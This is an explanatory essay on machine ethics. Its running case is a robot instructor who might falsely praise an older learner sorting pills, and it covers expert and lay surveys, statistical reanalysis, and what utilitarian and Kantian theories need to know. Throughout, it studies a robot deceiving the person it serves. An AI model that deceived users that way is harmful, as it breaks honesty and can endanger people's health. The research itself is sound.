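# Applying ethical theories with limited information: expert judgement as a model for machine decisions

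## What does it mean for a machine to apply an ethical theory with limited information?

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines that take moral considerations into account when they make choices. Researchers in the field draw on computer science and moral philosophy. Many of the choices they study are small and domestic, such as one that arises in a lesson on sorting pills.

An older adult is learning to sort medication into a pill organiser with a human or robot instructor. The learner has made mistakes, is frustrated, and might refuse to continue. May the instructor falsely say that the pills are in the right places to keep the learner practising?

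The pill-sorting lesson comes from a project at Georgia Tech and Penn State, which Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) introduced in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (HRI is human-robot interaction). An instructor might be tempted to give false praise to keep a learner going. Sorting one's own pills gives a person more independence, as Cruz, Chen and colleagues point out in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, and it is also a common motor exercise for patients with Parkinson's disease. But learning it is frustrating, especially for people with cognitive impairments, and embarrassment can put patients off the training altogether. False praise also carries risks. A badly filled organiser can kill, which is why Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) class the task as high-risk in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. The learner may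 also never discover the lie. Cruz and colleagues compare it with a swimming teacher who promises to catch a child and then does not. The child finds out at once, but the pill learner may hear false praise many times without knowing it.

### Programming a theory in, or learning from judgements

The philosopher James Moor distinguished between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent, such as a pill dispenser that will not open twice in one morning, does no moral reasoning of its own; its makers dealt with safety when they designed it. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning to decide, as a robot would if it chose between praise and correction on moral grounds. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) report this distinction but criticise Moor for never defining an agent. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines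 with some sensitivity to ethical considerations built in.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish machine ethics from the neighbouring field of AI alignment by method. Machine ethicists try to give a machine explicit moral reasoning, while alignment researchers mostly shape its behaviour through human preferences and feedback, typically without any explicit moral representation.

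Designers of ethical machines can work top-down, bottom-up, or combine the two approaches. Tolmeijer and colleagues trace this division to a 2005 paper by Allen and colleagues. In a top-down design, the programmer writes an ethical theory into the machine, as rules or as a quantity to maximise. The pill robot might have a rule against false statements, or a formula for expected well-being, and would use it to work out what to tell the learner. In a bottom-up design, the machine starts with no such rule or formula. People judge whether false praise was acceptable in each of many lessons, and the machine learns a pattern that it can extend to lessons nobody judged. In a hybrid design, the programmer fixes some commitments and the machine learns the rest. For example, the robot might never give false praise about heart medication, but learn from examples how frank to be about vitamins.

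Arkin and colleagues see the appeal of fixed rules, because the rules have an identifiable source (the Geneva Conventions, in a military case). They are warier of machines that copy a good human example, since such a machine may also pick up cultural biases and adapt poorly to new situations. They plan to collect cases that each pair a situation with the action an ethicist says a given framework recommends, rather than code utilitarianism or Kant's theory directly. The robot therefore learns the ethicist's interpretation of the theory. One could call this bottom-up, because the robot works from examples, or hybrid, because each example is based on a theory. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, concede that readers can draw the line between the two differently.

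Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that computer scientists working without philosophers may implement a faulty interpretation of an ethical theory, and that philosophers working on their own may produce something too abstract to implement.

### The five frameworks

A framework here means a normative ethical theory that someone uses to judge an action. Arkin and colleagues planned to use at least three: utilitarianism, Kant's theory, and W. D. Ross's account of duties that can override one another. When Chen and colleagues later surveyed ethicists, the list had grown to five and no longer included Ross's theory.

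Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the greatest net well-being, counting everyone it affects. An article in Scientific American describes the classical version, from Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, as "moral arithmetic" on units of pleasure and displeasure. In the pill lesson, a utilitarian would ask whether false praise leaves the learner and everyone else affected better off in total than the truth would.

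For Immanuel Kant, rightness depends on duty, not results. Zhong and colleagues give two formulations of his test, the categorical imperative. The first is to act only on a maxim (a personal rule of action) that you could will as a universal law, and the second is to treat humanity as an end, never merely as a means. A Kantian instructor would ask whether everyone could adopt the rule "deceive learners when they are frustrated", and whether the lie bypasses the learner's judgement about their own medicine.

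The ethics of care starts from the fact that people depend on one another. Its proponents, including Virginia Held, whose book Chen and colleagues cite for the framework, give moral weight to particular relationships and to the needs of the person in one's care. An instructor applying it would ask what this learner needs from them, and whether false praise would maintain or erode the trust between them.

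The justice theory in the survey comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would agree to if none of them knew their place in society, and he argued for equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. He developed the theory for a society's main institutions, so applying it to a single conversation stretches it somewhat. The closest question is probably whether people would accept a practice of false praise if they did not know whether they would be the instructor or the learner.

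Virtue ethicists hold that the right thing to do is what a virtuous person would do. Aristotle's examples of virtues include justice, courage and temperance. Here a virtue ethicist would ask what an honest, kind and patient teacher would say to a learner who has just made a mistake.

### What "limited information" can hide

Each of the five questions depends on different facts, and a short description of the lesson will leave many of them out. Baum and Slavkovik's model offers an exact way to describe this problem. An agent faces a finite list of options, A, in a context, c. Each option has a list of factors, F, some of which are morally relevant in that context. The agent has to identify those factors and use them to evaluate the options before it can sort the options into permissible and forbidden. For the pill instructor, A might contain three options: say the sorting is right, point out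 the errors, or praise the effort without mentioning the result.

A sparse scenario is a short description of a choice that leaves out facts a judge might want. In Baum and Slavkovik's terms, it lists only some of the morally relevant factors. A missing fact is an omitted fact that could change the verdict. A judge can also be unsure for other reasons.

Empirical uncertainty means not knowing what the facts are or what an action will cause. A misplaced pill wastes a few minutes if a nurse checks the organiser before the learner takes anything from it, but it could put the learner in hospital if nobody checks. The description "older adult, half the pills wrong, frustrated" fits both situations, and one more sentence would be enough to distinguish them.

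Even if the instructor knew that nobody checks, that the pills are for blood pressure, and that the learner will quit at the first criticism, there could still be interpretive uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a framework implies for a case. Two Kantians might disagree about whether an instructor is lying when they say "you're doing well" to someone whose effort is good but whose sorting is bad. Arkin and colleagues describe similar disagreements among utilitarians, who may differ over whether the number of people affected matters more than the duration of the effect, or over how widely to draw the analysis. Discussion may not resolve this uncertainty. When two philosophers and a computer scientist classified existing ethical machines by type of theory for Tolmeijer and colleagues, they still disagreed on four papers after several rounds of discussion.

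Moral uncertainty is not knowing which ethical framework is correct. If, for example, utilitarianism permitted the false praise and Kantian ethics forbade it, the instructor would have to choose between them even with no doubt about the facts or about what each theory implies. More detail about the pills would not help the instructor choose. Arkin and colleagues trace this kind of disagreement to different views of the fundamental purpose of ethics, which is respect for persons in Kantian ethics and the good of society in utilitarianism.

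A survey answer can conflate different kinds of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues let their ethicists answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and allowed that the reason for uncertainty might be the expert's familiarity with the framework or something else. An ethicist who marks "uncertain" under the ethics of care may be missing a fact about the learner, or may have enough facts but not know what a care ethicist would conclude from them. Moral uncertainty, which concerns which theory is true, hardly affects the answer because the question names the framework. Someone else will have to deal with that uncertainty when the robot has five recommendations and can follow only one.

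### Ethicists' answers as the robot's cases

A teaching robot would know very little about its learner. It could count misplaced pills and might infer frustration from the learner's face or voice. It would probably not know whether a nurse checks the pill organiser, or whether the learner once asked for honest feedback even if it was unwelcome. The approach under study gives ethicists similarly limited information about the situation, asks them what each framework implies, and uses their answers as the robot's model.

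Arkin and colleagues write up versions of the pill lesson and of a board game with a child, and ask ethicists to derive a recommendation from each framework. Each situation, together with its recommendations, becomes a case. The robot then uses case-based reasoning, an AI method that handles a new problem by recalling a similar old one and adapting its solution. It compares the current lesson with the stored cases, using measures of similarity, and carries over a recommendation from a close match. The abstract of *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*, from the same project, suggests that the features of a situation might one day also determine which framework the robot should apply. The robot would then have to choose both the framework and the matching case from a handful of observations.

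One reason to give ethicists only the information the robot has is that extra details could lead the robot to apply their answers to the wrong cases. Suppose a stored case reads "older adult, one pill misplaced, frustrated", but the ethicist who judged it also knew that a nurse would check the pills, and answered yes for that reason. The robot would also retrieve that yes in lessons where nobody checks the pills, because its record doesn't distinguish the two kinds of lesson. Leaving the nurse out of the description prevents this error, but the ethicist must then give one answer for both kinds. This argument is an inference from the project's plan. Arkin and colleagues say only that people will judge the same situations that the robot will face.

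The scheme first assumes that experts can answer from so little information. If a utilitarian cannot answer from "frustrated, half the pills wrong", the robot's store of cases will have gaps. Some of the stored answers may also rest on unrecorded guesses about nurses and medicines, with each ethicist guessing differently. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner, who are members of the project, write in *A Metaethical Reflection* that acting ethically towards someone will at times require a detailed profile of that person and an assessment of their current emotional state. A robot may manage something like the assessment, but it has no profile. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, another paper on the project's surveys, recommends starting with narrow and strictly defined situations, such as deception in a board game. A few features seem more likely to be enough there than in a lesson about someone's heart pills.

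The scheme also assumes that the experts' answers apply to a machine. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner say that they base the programming of robots on judgements about how people interact with each other. Yet they ask whether people and robots need to reach the same conclusions, because a person may have compelling reasons to put family first and it is not obvious that a robot should do the same.

Cruz and colleagues have some evidence from lay people, rather than ethicists, on whether it matters if the deceiver is a human or a robot. They ran three surveys with about 80 usable responses each, one with human instructors and two with robots. In the pill lesson, most answers opposed deception by either kind of instructor. Pooled across the lesson's different versions, 76% opposed it for a human, 86% for a robot described in writing, and 77% for a robot when a video accompanied the text. In the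 board game, 71% of answers accepted deception in a child's favour when the child's opponent was an adult, but only 51% did when it was a robot. Different people answered each survey, which may explain some of the gap, but a drop that large suggests that the deceiver's identity matters.

How well an expert's judgement about a human applies to a robot may also depend on the ethical framework. A utilitarian could reuse a verdict about a human instructor wherever the robot's praise had the same effects. An ethicist of care who approved of a white lie because two people had known and trusted each other for years would have to reconsider if a newly introduced robot told the lie.

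## What did ethicists decide when they were given only a few facts?

In early 2020, Chen and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Penn State surveyed ordinary adults and ethicists about the pill lesson and the board game. In January they collected 100 valid responses from ordinary adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In February, 22 of the 30 ethicists they had invited replied. The ordinary adults gave folk judgements, meaning their own views of what was acceptable, with no framework named. The ethicists gave expert judgements, meaning what a person applying each named framework would conclude.

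The team counted philosophy professors who taught ethics at an academic institution as ethics experts, a proxy the team calls imperfect in *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*. Three of the researchers (Borenstein, Wagner and Arkin) drew up a list of candidates among themselves, according to *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*. Nearly three quarters of those invited replied, but the 22 ethicists all came from that list, so they are not a random sample of ethics teachers. Someone who teaches Kant every year may also be less sure of the ethics of care. The survey partly allowed for this by telling the ethicists to answer only as many questions as they felt comfortable with.

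The lay respondents all lived in the United States. Sixty percent were men, and 56% reported having completed an undergraduate degree.

### The thirteen questions

In the pill lesson, a healthcare professional taught an older adult and wanted to keep them engaged with the task. The lay survey asked whether it would be okay for the professional to encourage the learner by falsely telling them they had done the task correctly. Respondents answered for eight situations. The learner had made no mistakes, made one mistake, got half the task wrong or got all of it wrong, and in each case was either calm or very frustrated.

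The game was Connect Four, played by an adult and a six-year-old. It had five questions:

- The child makes a poor move and stays calm. May the adult play badly to let the child win?
- The child makes a poor move and is frustrated. May the adult play badly to let the child win?
- The child makes a poor move, is frustrated, and tries to take two turns in a row. May the adult allow it?
- The child is frustrated after five games without a win. May the adult play badly in the next game and let the child win?
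- The child is frustrated after five games without a win, and tries to take two turns in a row in the next one. May the adult allow it?

The ethicists saw the same thirteen situations in slightly different words. They answered each one under all five frameworks and could add a framework of their own. They could also answer "uncertain". Lay respondents did not have that option, so those who thought the answer depended on the medicine had to pick a side.

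Most lay respondents rejected giving false information in all eight pill situations, regardless of how frustrated the learner was or how badly the sorting had gone. In the game, most accepted playing badly in all three questions about doing so, and rejected letting the child break the rules in the other two.

Two of the pill answers are strange. When the learner has made no mistakes, it is true to say that they did the task correctly, yet most people said no to telling them so. They were probably reacting to the words "false information", or thought that a learner who was doing well needed no lies, rather than meaning that an instructor should withhold deserved praise. If a robot using these answers as stored cases recorded the act as "tell the learner the sorting is correct" and the answer as "no", it would have a reason not to tell a learner that they had filled the pill organiser correctly.

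### Why the team left facts out

Several ethicists commented that their answers depended on what the scenario did or did not mention. For the pill lesson, some said that the risk of taking or not taking the pills could change their decision. This risk is a missing fact, as defined earlier, because the description they were given fits both a missed vitamin and a missed blood thinner.

*Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality* gives three reasons why the researchers deliberately left such facts out. More details would have made the questions longer and more complex. The researchers did not know in advance which details would influence people most. They also wanted the experts to decide on limited information, "just as a robot might be asked to".

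The first two reasons are practical, and the comments have since weakened the second by identifying at least one influential detail. The robot's own ignorance is the more interesting reason, but it doesn't explain this omission very well. A robot that can tell that half the pills are in the wrong place must have some record of where they belong. That record would probably come from a prescription or a medication schedule, which would also identify the medicines. The robot might not know whether a nurse checks the organiser, or how the learner feels about being lied to, but its designers could easily tell it how dangerous the pills are. So the survey may have left out a fact that a real pill-sorting robot would have.

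### How often the ethicists were uncertain

Chen and colleagues report that 22% of the expert responses on pill sorting were "uncertain", compared with 38% of those on the game. The rates also differed by framework. For social justice theory, more than half of the ethicists were uncertain in both scenarios.

Justice theory therefore accounts for a good deal of the uncertainty about pills. If the five frameworks contributed equally to the 22%, and justice theory's rate was over 50%, the other four must have averaged less than 15%. The same calculation for the game gives a ceiling of 35% for the other four's average, so the uncertainty may have been spread more widely across the frameworks in that case.

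The harmless game scenario produced more doubt than the dangerous pill scenario, which is a little surprising given the ethicists' comments about risk. One explanation may be that the possibility of serious harm is enough to settle the pill question under most theories, even for an ethicist who doesn't know which pills they are. The game has no similar deciding factor. An ethicist has to decide whether a deliberately weak move counts as deception for a Kantian, or whether a generous adult would make one, and knowing more about the child may not help. If so, much of the uncertainty about the game comes from how to interpret the theories, while much of the uncertainty about the pills comes from missing facts. The survey can't confirm this because ethicists who ticked "uncertain" did not have to say why.

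Chen and colleagues removed the uncertain answers before comparing the two scenarios. This is a common way to get a yes-or-no dataset, but it changes what the percentages mean. Suppose that under justice theory eight of 22 ethicists answer no, two answer yes, and twelve are uncertain. Once the uncertain answers are removed, 80% of the remaining ethicists oppose the lie, compared with 36% of the whole group. A robot's designer who saw only the 80% figure would think that justice theory led to a clear verdict, even though most of the ethicists were uncertain.

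Removing the "uncertain" answers may also favour ethicists who were willing to make assumptions. Given the same sparse description, one ethicist may fill the gaps with assumptions about the learner or the medicine and give a definite answer, while a more cautious colleague who knows the theory equally well ticks "uncertain". Removing the cautious answers also discards useful information, since a machine that is itself short of facts could treat the experts' uncertainty as a reason to ask a human or to say nothing.

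### How the team compared the two scenarios

Chen and colleagues compared two cases to find out whether people were more willing to accept deception in the game than in the pill lesson. In the first, the older adult and the child had each made one mistake and were frustrated. In the second, the older adult had got half the sorting wrong, the child had lost five games in a row, and both were frustrated.

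Each respondent gave a yes-or-no answer about both scenarios, so the team used McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data of this kind. The test uses only the discordant pairs, which come from people who said yes to one deception and no to the other. Ethicists who would forbid both deceptions, or allow both, give no evidence of a difference between the scenarios. If the scenarios made no difference, a discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way.

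For small samples, the exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. Let n be the number of discordant pairs and k the number that went the less common way. The two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. (If the result exceeds 1, p is 1.) Take six discordant pairs, five one way and one the other. The sum in the brackets is 1 + 6 = 7, and 2ⁿ is 64, so p is 14/64, or 0.21875. Chen and colleagues report 0.2188 for utilitarianism in the case with one mistake.

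With so few experts, a p-value is nearly always enough to work out how they split. The table gives the p-values from Chen and colleagues and the expert splits calculated from them. For the lay respondents, the team could use the large-sample version of the test, which does not determine the counts in the same way.

| Judged by | One mistake each: p | Implied split | Serious difficulties: p | Implied split |
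|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk judgement | 0.0553 | | 0.0000 | |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 5–1 | 0.002 | 10–0 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 5–0 | 0.0323 | probably 6–0 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 3–0 | 0.125 | 4–0 or 6–1 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 6–0 | 0.001 | 11–0 or 14–1 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 4–0 or 6–1 | 0.0078 | 8–0 |

The figure of 0.0323 for Kantian ethics in the second case is probably a misprint. No split of 22 or fewer pairs gives exactly that value, but a split of six to none gives 0.03125, which rounds to 0.0313.

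### What the p-values can and cannot support

At the usual threshold of 0.05, Chen and colleagues found a significant difference for only one framework in the first case, the ethics of care. In the second case, they found a significant difference for the lay respondents and for every framework except social justice theory. Where the difference was significant, people were stricter about the pills.

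Justice theory seems to have had too few discordant pairs for the test to produce a significant result, so its results aren't evidence that it treats the two scenarios alike. When all n discordant pairs agree, the formula for the p-value reduces to 2/2ⁿ. This gives 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.03125 for six, so the test can't produce a significant result with fewer than six. In the first case, justice theory seems to have had three pairs, all going the same way, which give a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible for three. In the second, it most likely had four, also unanimous, which give the minimum of 0.125. (Seven pairs split 6–1 would also give 0.125, but so many answers were uncertain that at most ten ethicists could have supplied them.) The few ethicists who distinguished the scenarios under justice theory nearly all did so in the same direction.

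Pairs are scarce partly because uncertain answers were removed, which excludes any ethicist who was uncertain about either scenario. The average rates of uncertainty were 22% and 38%. Assuming that all 22 ethicists answered every question, a typical comparison would keep about fourteen of them if the same people were uncertain both times and about nine if different people were. The comparison then also excludes those who gave the same answer twice.

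For Kantian ethics, one more ethicist was probably enough to make the result significant. In the first case, all five discordant pairs agreed, and the result was not significant. In the second, there were probably six, all in agreement, and the result was significant. Yet Chen and colleagues take the larger number of significant frameworks in the second case as a sign that the learner's performance matters to each theory. For utilitarianism, there does seem to have been a real shift, from 5–1 to 10–0, but the comparison cannot show what caused it. The pill learner did worse in the second case, but the child's situation also changed, from one poor move to five lost games. The ethicists may have become stricter about the pills or more lenient about the game. Comparing each ethicist's answer for one misplaced pill with the same ethicist's answer for half the pills would have tested the effect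 of performance more directly.

The table also contains twelve tests. If the tests were independent and only chance were at work, the probability of at least one p-value under 0.05 could be as high as 46%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.0042. Three results remain significant, all in the second case: folk judgement, utilitarianism and the ethics of care. Virtue ethics, at 0.0078, is significant only under the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among accepted results. Under the Bonferroni correction, a framework would need at least nine discordant pairs, all in agreement, so justice theory had almost no chance of reaching significance.

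So there is reasonable evidence that ethicists applying utilitarianism or the ethics of care are stricter about the pill lie when things are going badly. The team suggests that the serious consequences of a sorting error may explain this. That is plausible and agrees with the ethicists' comments, but the scenarios differ in more than risk. One involves an older adult and the other a child. The professional also tells the learner something false, whereas the adult playing the board game makes weak moves without saying anything. A Kantian might well object to the false statement but tolerate the weak moves, even if sorting errors were harmless.

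### From human instructors to robots

All the questions in 2020 were about a person, either a healthcare professional or an adult playing a game. But the ethicists had read in their invitation that the survey concerned norms that might "govern a robot's behavior". Some may therefore have pictured a robot while reading about a person, and their "yes" or "no" answers don't show which of them did.

In *From HHI to HRI* (HHI is human-human interaction), Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their data had so far covered only dealings between people. They call whether the findings carry over to robots "largely an open question". They also wanted to separate age from the other features of the scenarios, because an adult is presumably entitled to respect for their autonomy, but that principle may apply less to a young child, or not at all. In the 2020 surveys the older adult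 always faced the high risk and the child always faced the low one, so nobody could tell whether age or the level of risk had made people stricter.

Cruz and colleagues ran new lay surveys to cover the missing combinations. They added a low-risk board game against an older adult. For a child at high risk, they used a swimming lesson in which the teacher makes a false promise to get the child to jump into the deep end. They could not use pills because nobody asks young children to sort their own medication.

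The researchers publicly registered five hypotheses, then ran the three surveys in January and February 2023. The first survey was about humans and the other two were about robots. They recruited 100 new respondents for each survey from Mechanical Turk and kept 86, 82 and 78 responses after discarding incomplete or off-topic submissions. Respondents in the third survey also watched videos of the robot in every scenario except the swimming lesson, because the researchers did not want to stage a dangerous scene with a child. Each person gave yes-or-no answers about all four scenarios, rated their confidence, and explained their reasoning.

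As the team had predicted, most answers opposed deception in both the swimming lesson and the pill lesson. For swimming, 71% of answers opposed it with a human teacher, 82% with a robot in the second survey and 67% with a robot in the third.

The last two swimming figures both come from groups that judged a robot teacher from text alone, yet they differ by 15 percentage points. The videos of the other scenarios may have affected the third group, or the two samples may have contained different people. Either way, two of these surveys can differ by that much even when the scenario is the same. The ten-point difference between human and robot instructors in the written pill lesson is smaller, so it is weak evidence that the type of instructor mattered.

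The difference in the board game is harder to dismiss. In Cruz and colleagues' own counts, acceptance of deception in the child's favour is about 20 percentage points lower with a robot opponent, although they conclude that people judged deception by robots and by humans similarly when they read about it in text. Even if one counts each respondent only once, the gap is nearly three standard errors. It is also larger than the unexplained gap in the swimming lesson, though not by much. The team posted the surveys weeks apart and did not assign people to them at random, so a randomised comparison would be worth having.

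Counting each respondent once matters because the team pooled several answers per person, about seven for the pills, four for swimming and three for each version of the game. Their binomial test treats these answers as independent, so 82 people can count as 246 observations. The pill result would stand under any reasonable method. The finding that people accept a robot's deception of an older adult in the game, with 60% in favour, is less secure. Its published p-value is 0.0008, but if each person's three answers always agreed, there would be only 82 independent observations and the p-value would be around 0.04, above the team's corrected threshold of 0.025.

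The other hypotheses compared children with older adults, again using McNemar's test. In the high-risk scenarios, respondents were no more willing to deceive one than the other when both learners were frustrated. When both were calm and doing well, respondents were clearly more willing to deceive the child. In the survey with human instructors, 26 people accepted deceiving the young swimmer but not the older adult, and 7 accepted the reverse. With robots, the splits were 24 to 5 and 18 to 3. The difference might be due to age, or it might be that a false promise still has a purpose for a calm child who has yet to jump, whereas an instructor has little reason to lie to a calm adult who is sorting well.

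For the board game the team predicted that age would make no difference, and took mostly non-significant results as agreement. This has the same weakness as reading equality into the justice results, since a test that fails to find a difference has not shown that there is none. Of the nine comparisons, two fell below 0.05, and they point in opposite directions. With a human opponent and a player who was upset and doing badly, 16 people accepted deceiving only the child and 5 only the older adult. With a robot described in text and a player who was upset but doing well, 5 accepted deceiving only the child and 18 only the older adult, and that result (p = 0.0106) survives the team's correction. Age may well matter here, in a way that depends on who is doing the deceiving. (Two of the other printed p-values do not match their counts. The correct ones, about 0.26 and 0.19, are still not significant.)

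All 300 people in this round were lay respondents, so the team has no matching expert judgements about robots. It can only extrapolate from 22 people's answers about a human to estimate what ethicists think each theory implies about a robot that gives false praise.

The lay respondents' written explanations give some idea of what people draw on when a description is short. Two analysts sorted the explanations into categories, disagreed on about a quarter, and settled those by discussion. Among people who opposed all deception in the pill lesson, the most common reason was that a mistake could cause serious harm or death. It appeared in 48% of their explanations when the instructor was human, and in 61% and 65% in the two robot surveys. In all three surveys, nobody mentioned the learner's frustration when explaining their pill answers, although the researchers had varied it from question to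 question. Some of the ethicists in 2020 had said that their answer could depend on how dangerous the pills were, but many lay respondents seem to have assumed that they were dangerous and answered accordingly.

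## What must each theory know before it can give a verdict?

People who apply different theories look for different facts, so the same short description can give one of them nearly everything they need and another almost nothing. A guess that the pills are dangerous matters a great deal to a utilitarian but less to a Kantian, who would object to the lie even if the organiser held only vitamins.

The robot would have even less information than the ethicists who answered the 2020 survey. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues label each stored case with only two facts: the learner's performance (acceptable or poor) and emotional state (calm or frustrated). That allows four situations, and the robot would use the same two labels to look up either a utilitarian or a Kantian answer. The team says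 it could easily add more labels, but which ones are worth adding depends on the theory.

Sometimes a judge can't reach a verdict because the description omits a fact, and one more sentence would settle the matter. But a theory may also address a different kind of question, and then a judge could know everything about the lesson and still not know what the theory implies.

In one version of the lesson, the learner has sorted half the items wrong and is very frustrated. May the instructor say that they are all correct?

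### Utilitarianism

Mill defended the theory in *Utilitarianism* (1861), and later writers turned it into a formal calculation. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, describes the usual form, in which everyone the decision might affect has a welfare function and the best option is the one with the highest expected total. To do this calculation, an instructor would need to know what they could say, the possible results of saying each thing, the probability of each result, and how much better or worse off each person would be.

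The measure is a problem even when the other facts are available. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, ask whether consequences can be compared, and on what basis. Here someone would have to weigh an afternoon's humiliation against a small chance of an overdose.

The survey's description covers very little of this. An act utilitarian, who applies the test to each act, can tell that the learner is upset and that half the pills are in the wrong place. They would also want to know what the pills are, whether anyone checks them, whether the learner would give up if the instructor corrected them, and whether the learner would find out about the lie.

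Research can supply some rough averages. Cruz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rehabilitation machine displayed less effort than patients were making. The patients tried harder and had better outcomes. They also cite studies in which people who knew that a robot had deceived them trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again. Neither finding applies easily to the pill lesson. The false display gave patients a reason to keep working, but telling a learner that the organiser is correct gives them a reason to stop looking for mistakes.

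Some judges also need to know how many people are affected, while others don't. Fisher and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is lying in the transmitter room of a television station, getting extremely painful shocks from equipment on his arm. Nobody can rescue him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. An act utilitarian needs to know how many people are watching, because enough small disappointments could outweigh Jones's pain. Someone who thinks that no number of viewers could justify leaving him there doesn't need to know. In the pill lesson, the others affected might include a spouse who relies on the learner, or future patients who hear that the staff lie.

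On the bare description, an act utilitarian would probably reject the lie. It may keep the learner practising for another session, but it could also lead them to take the wrong medicine, and praising their effort might bring most of the same benefit more safely. One added fact could reverse this verdict. If a nurse empties and refills the organiser after every lesson, the mistakes can't poison anyone, and the main harms left are slower learning and the chance that the learner discovers the lie. An act utilitarian who thought those harms were small would approve of the lie.

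A rule utilitarian asks which rule would have the best results if people generally accepted it, so they need to know less about this particular nurse and more about lessons of this kind. They need to know how often instructors misjudge what a learner can cope with, and whether patients hear about the practice and then stop believing what staff say about their medicines. These questions are hard to answer, but the answers are the same for every learner, so designers could look for them in advance. Fisher and colleagues describe some versions of rule utilitarianism as attempts to reconcile the theory with limits on information and computation.

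Mill made a similar move when critics objected that nobody has time to calculate consequences before acting. He replied that humanity had had its whole past to learn how actions tend to turn out, just as sailors go to sea with the almanac already calculated. He considered truthfulness one of the most important of these inherited rules, because so much of social life depends on trust in what people say. But he allowed exceptions, such as withholding bad news from a dangerously ill person when this would save them from great and undeserved harm. False praise about pills doesn't fit that exception well, because the bad news would protect the learner. A rule utilitarian would therefore reject it more firmly, and would need evidence to change their mind that false praise generally helps patients learn safely and that patients keep their trust when they find out.

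### Kantian ethics

Kant's best-known example in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get his loan. He therefore cannot will his maxim as a universal law.

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) wrote this test as a program, which makes it easy to see what information the test uses. A maxim (C, A, G) means "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". An agent who wills the maxim does A whenever C holds. The maxim is effective if G comes about when the agent wills the maxim and doesn't come about otherwise. The program prohibits the maxim if it would no longer be effective when everybody willed it.

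This follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant, on which a maxim fails if its universal adoption would defeat its own goal, even if the act itself would still be possible. Singh rejects the alternative, which prohibits only acts that would become impossible, because of cases like a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. Killing would remain possible however many mothers did this, so the alternative would not prohibit it. Korsgaard's interpretation does, because a woman who wants to sleep also wants to be alive, and if all mothers did this, her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

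For the pill lesson, C is that the learner is frustrated and has made mistakes, A is telling them that the sorting is correct, and G is keeping them at the task. The survey's description supplies all three. If every instructor did this, frustrated learners would know that the praise meant nothing, and it would stop encouraging them. The lie therefore fails the test, and the Kantian doesn't need to know what the pills are or whether a nurse checks them. Singh's proof that lying is wrong requires similarly little information. Its main factual assumption is that nobody will believe a particular falsehood if everyone utters it.

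However, the proof relies on a fact about the listener's psychology. Singh counts a knowing falsehood as a lie if its goal requires someone to believe it, and as a joke otherwise. The program prohibits lies and permits jokes. Suppose this learner keeps going because the instructor's voice is warm, and would do so even without believing the words. By these definitions the false praise is a joke, even if the learner believes it and takes the wrong pills on Tuesday. Singh acknowledges that both definitions are thin.

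Kant's humanity formulation deals with this case better. Santa Clara University's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* applies to care robots the usual argument that deceiving a person treats them as a mere means to an end. Kant says the lender in his example could not possibly agree to what the borrower is doing to him. Korsgaard explains that this is because the lie works only while the lender doesn't know what is going on, so he has no chance to agree or refuse. The same is true of a learner who believes the instructor, even if the instructor's voice is warm.

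Consent is therefore the added fact most likely to make a Kantian less certain. Suppose the learner said before the first lesson, "Tell me I'm doing well even when I'm not, or I'll give up." If both of them treat "well done" as a ritual, the words may deceive nobody. Kant wondered whether it was a lie to sign a letter "your obedient servant", and observed that nobody is taken in. But someone who has asked for encouragement has not necessarily asked to have a false belief about their medicine. If the learner did ask for that, Kantians could reasonably disagree, because the learner agreed to the policy in advance but has no opportunity to change their mind at the moment of the lie. The extra fact would turn a fairly clear no into uncertainty about how to interpret the theory.

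### Choosing which description to test

An instructor may be both lying to a patient about medicine and encouraging a learner who is about to give up. A maxim that mentions the lie fails Kant's test, while one that mentions only the encouragement seems to pass. In 1958 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected that the test is useless until someone stipulates what counts as a relevant description of an action, which is known as the problem of relevant descriptions. She made much the same objection to Mill, since nearly any act falls under several rules. A rule utilitarian may reach a different answer about "false praise" than about "false praise when a nurse checks the pills".

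People can exploit the problem by tailoring a maxim to themselves. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Few people have that name, so lenders would keep trusting borrowers, and the maxim passes. Rejecting it on the grounds that a person's name is morally irrelevant would require an account of which circumstances are relevant, and Singh concedes that the program doesn't have one.

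In the 2020 survey, the researchers chose how to describe the act. They asked about encouraging the learner by giving false information, so an ethicist who would have called it concealing a medication error had to start from the researchers' description.

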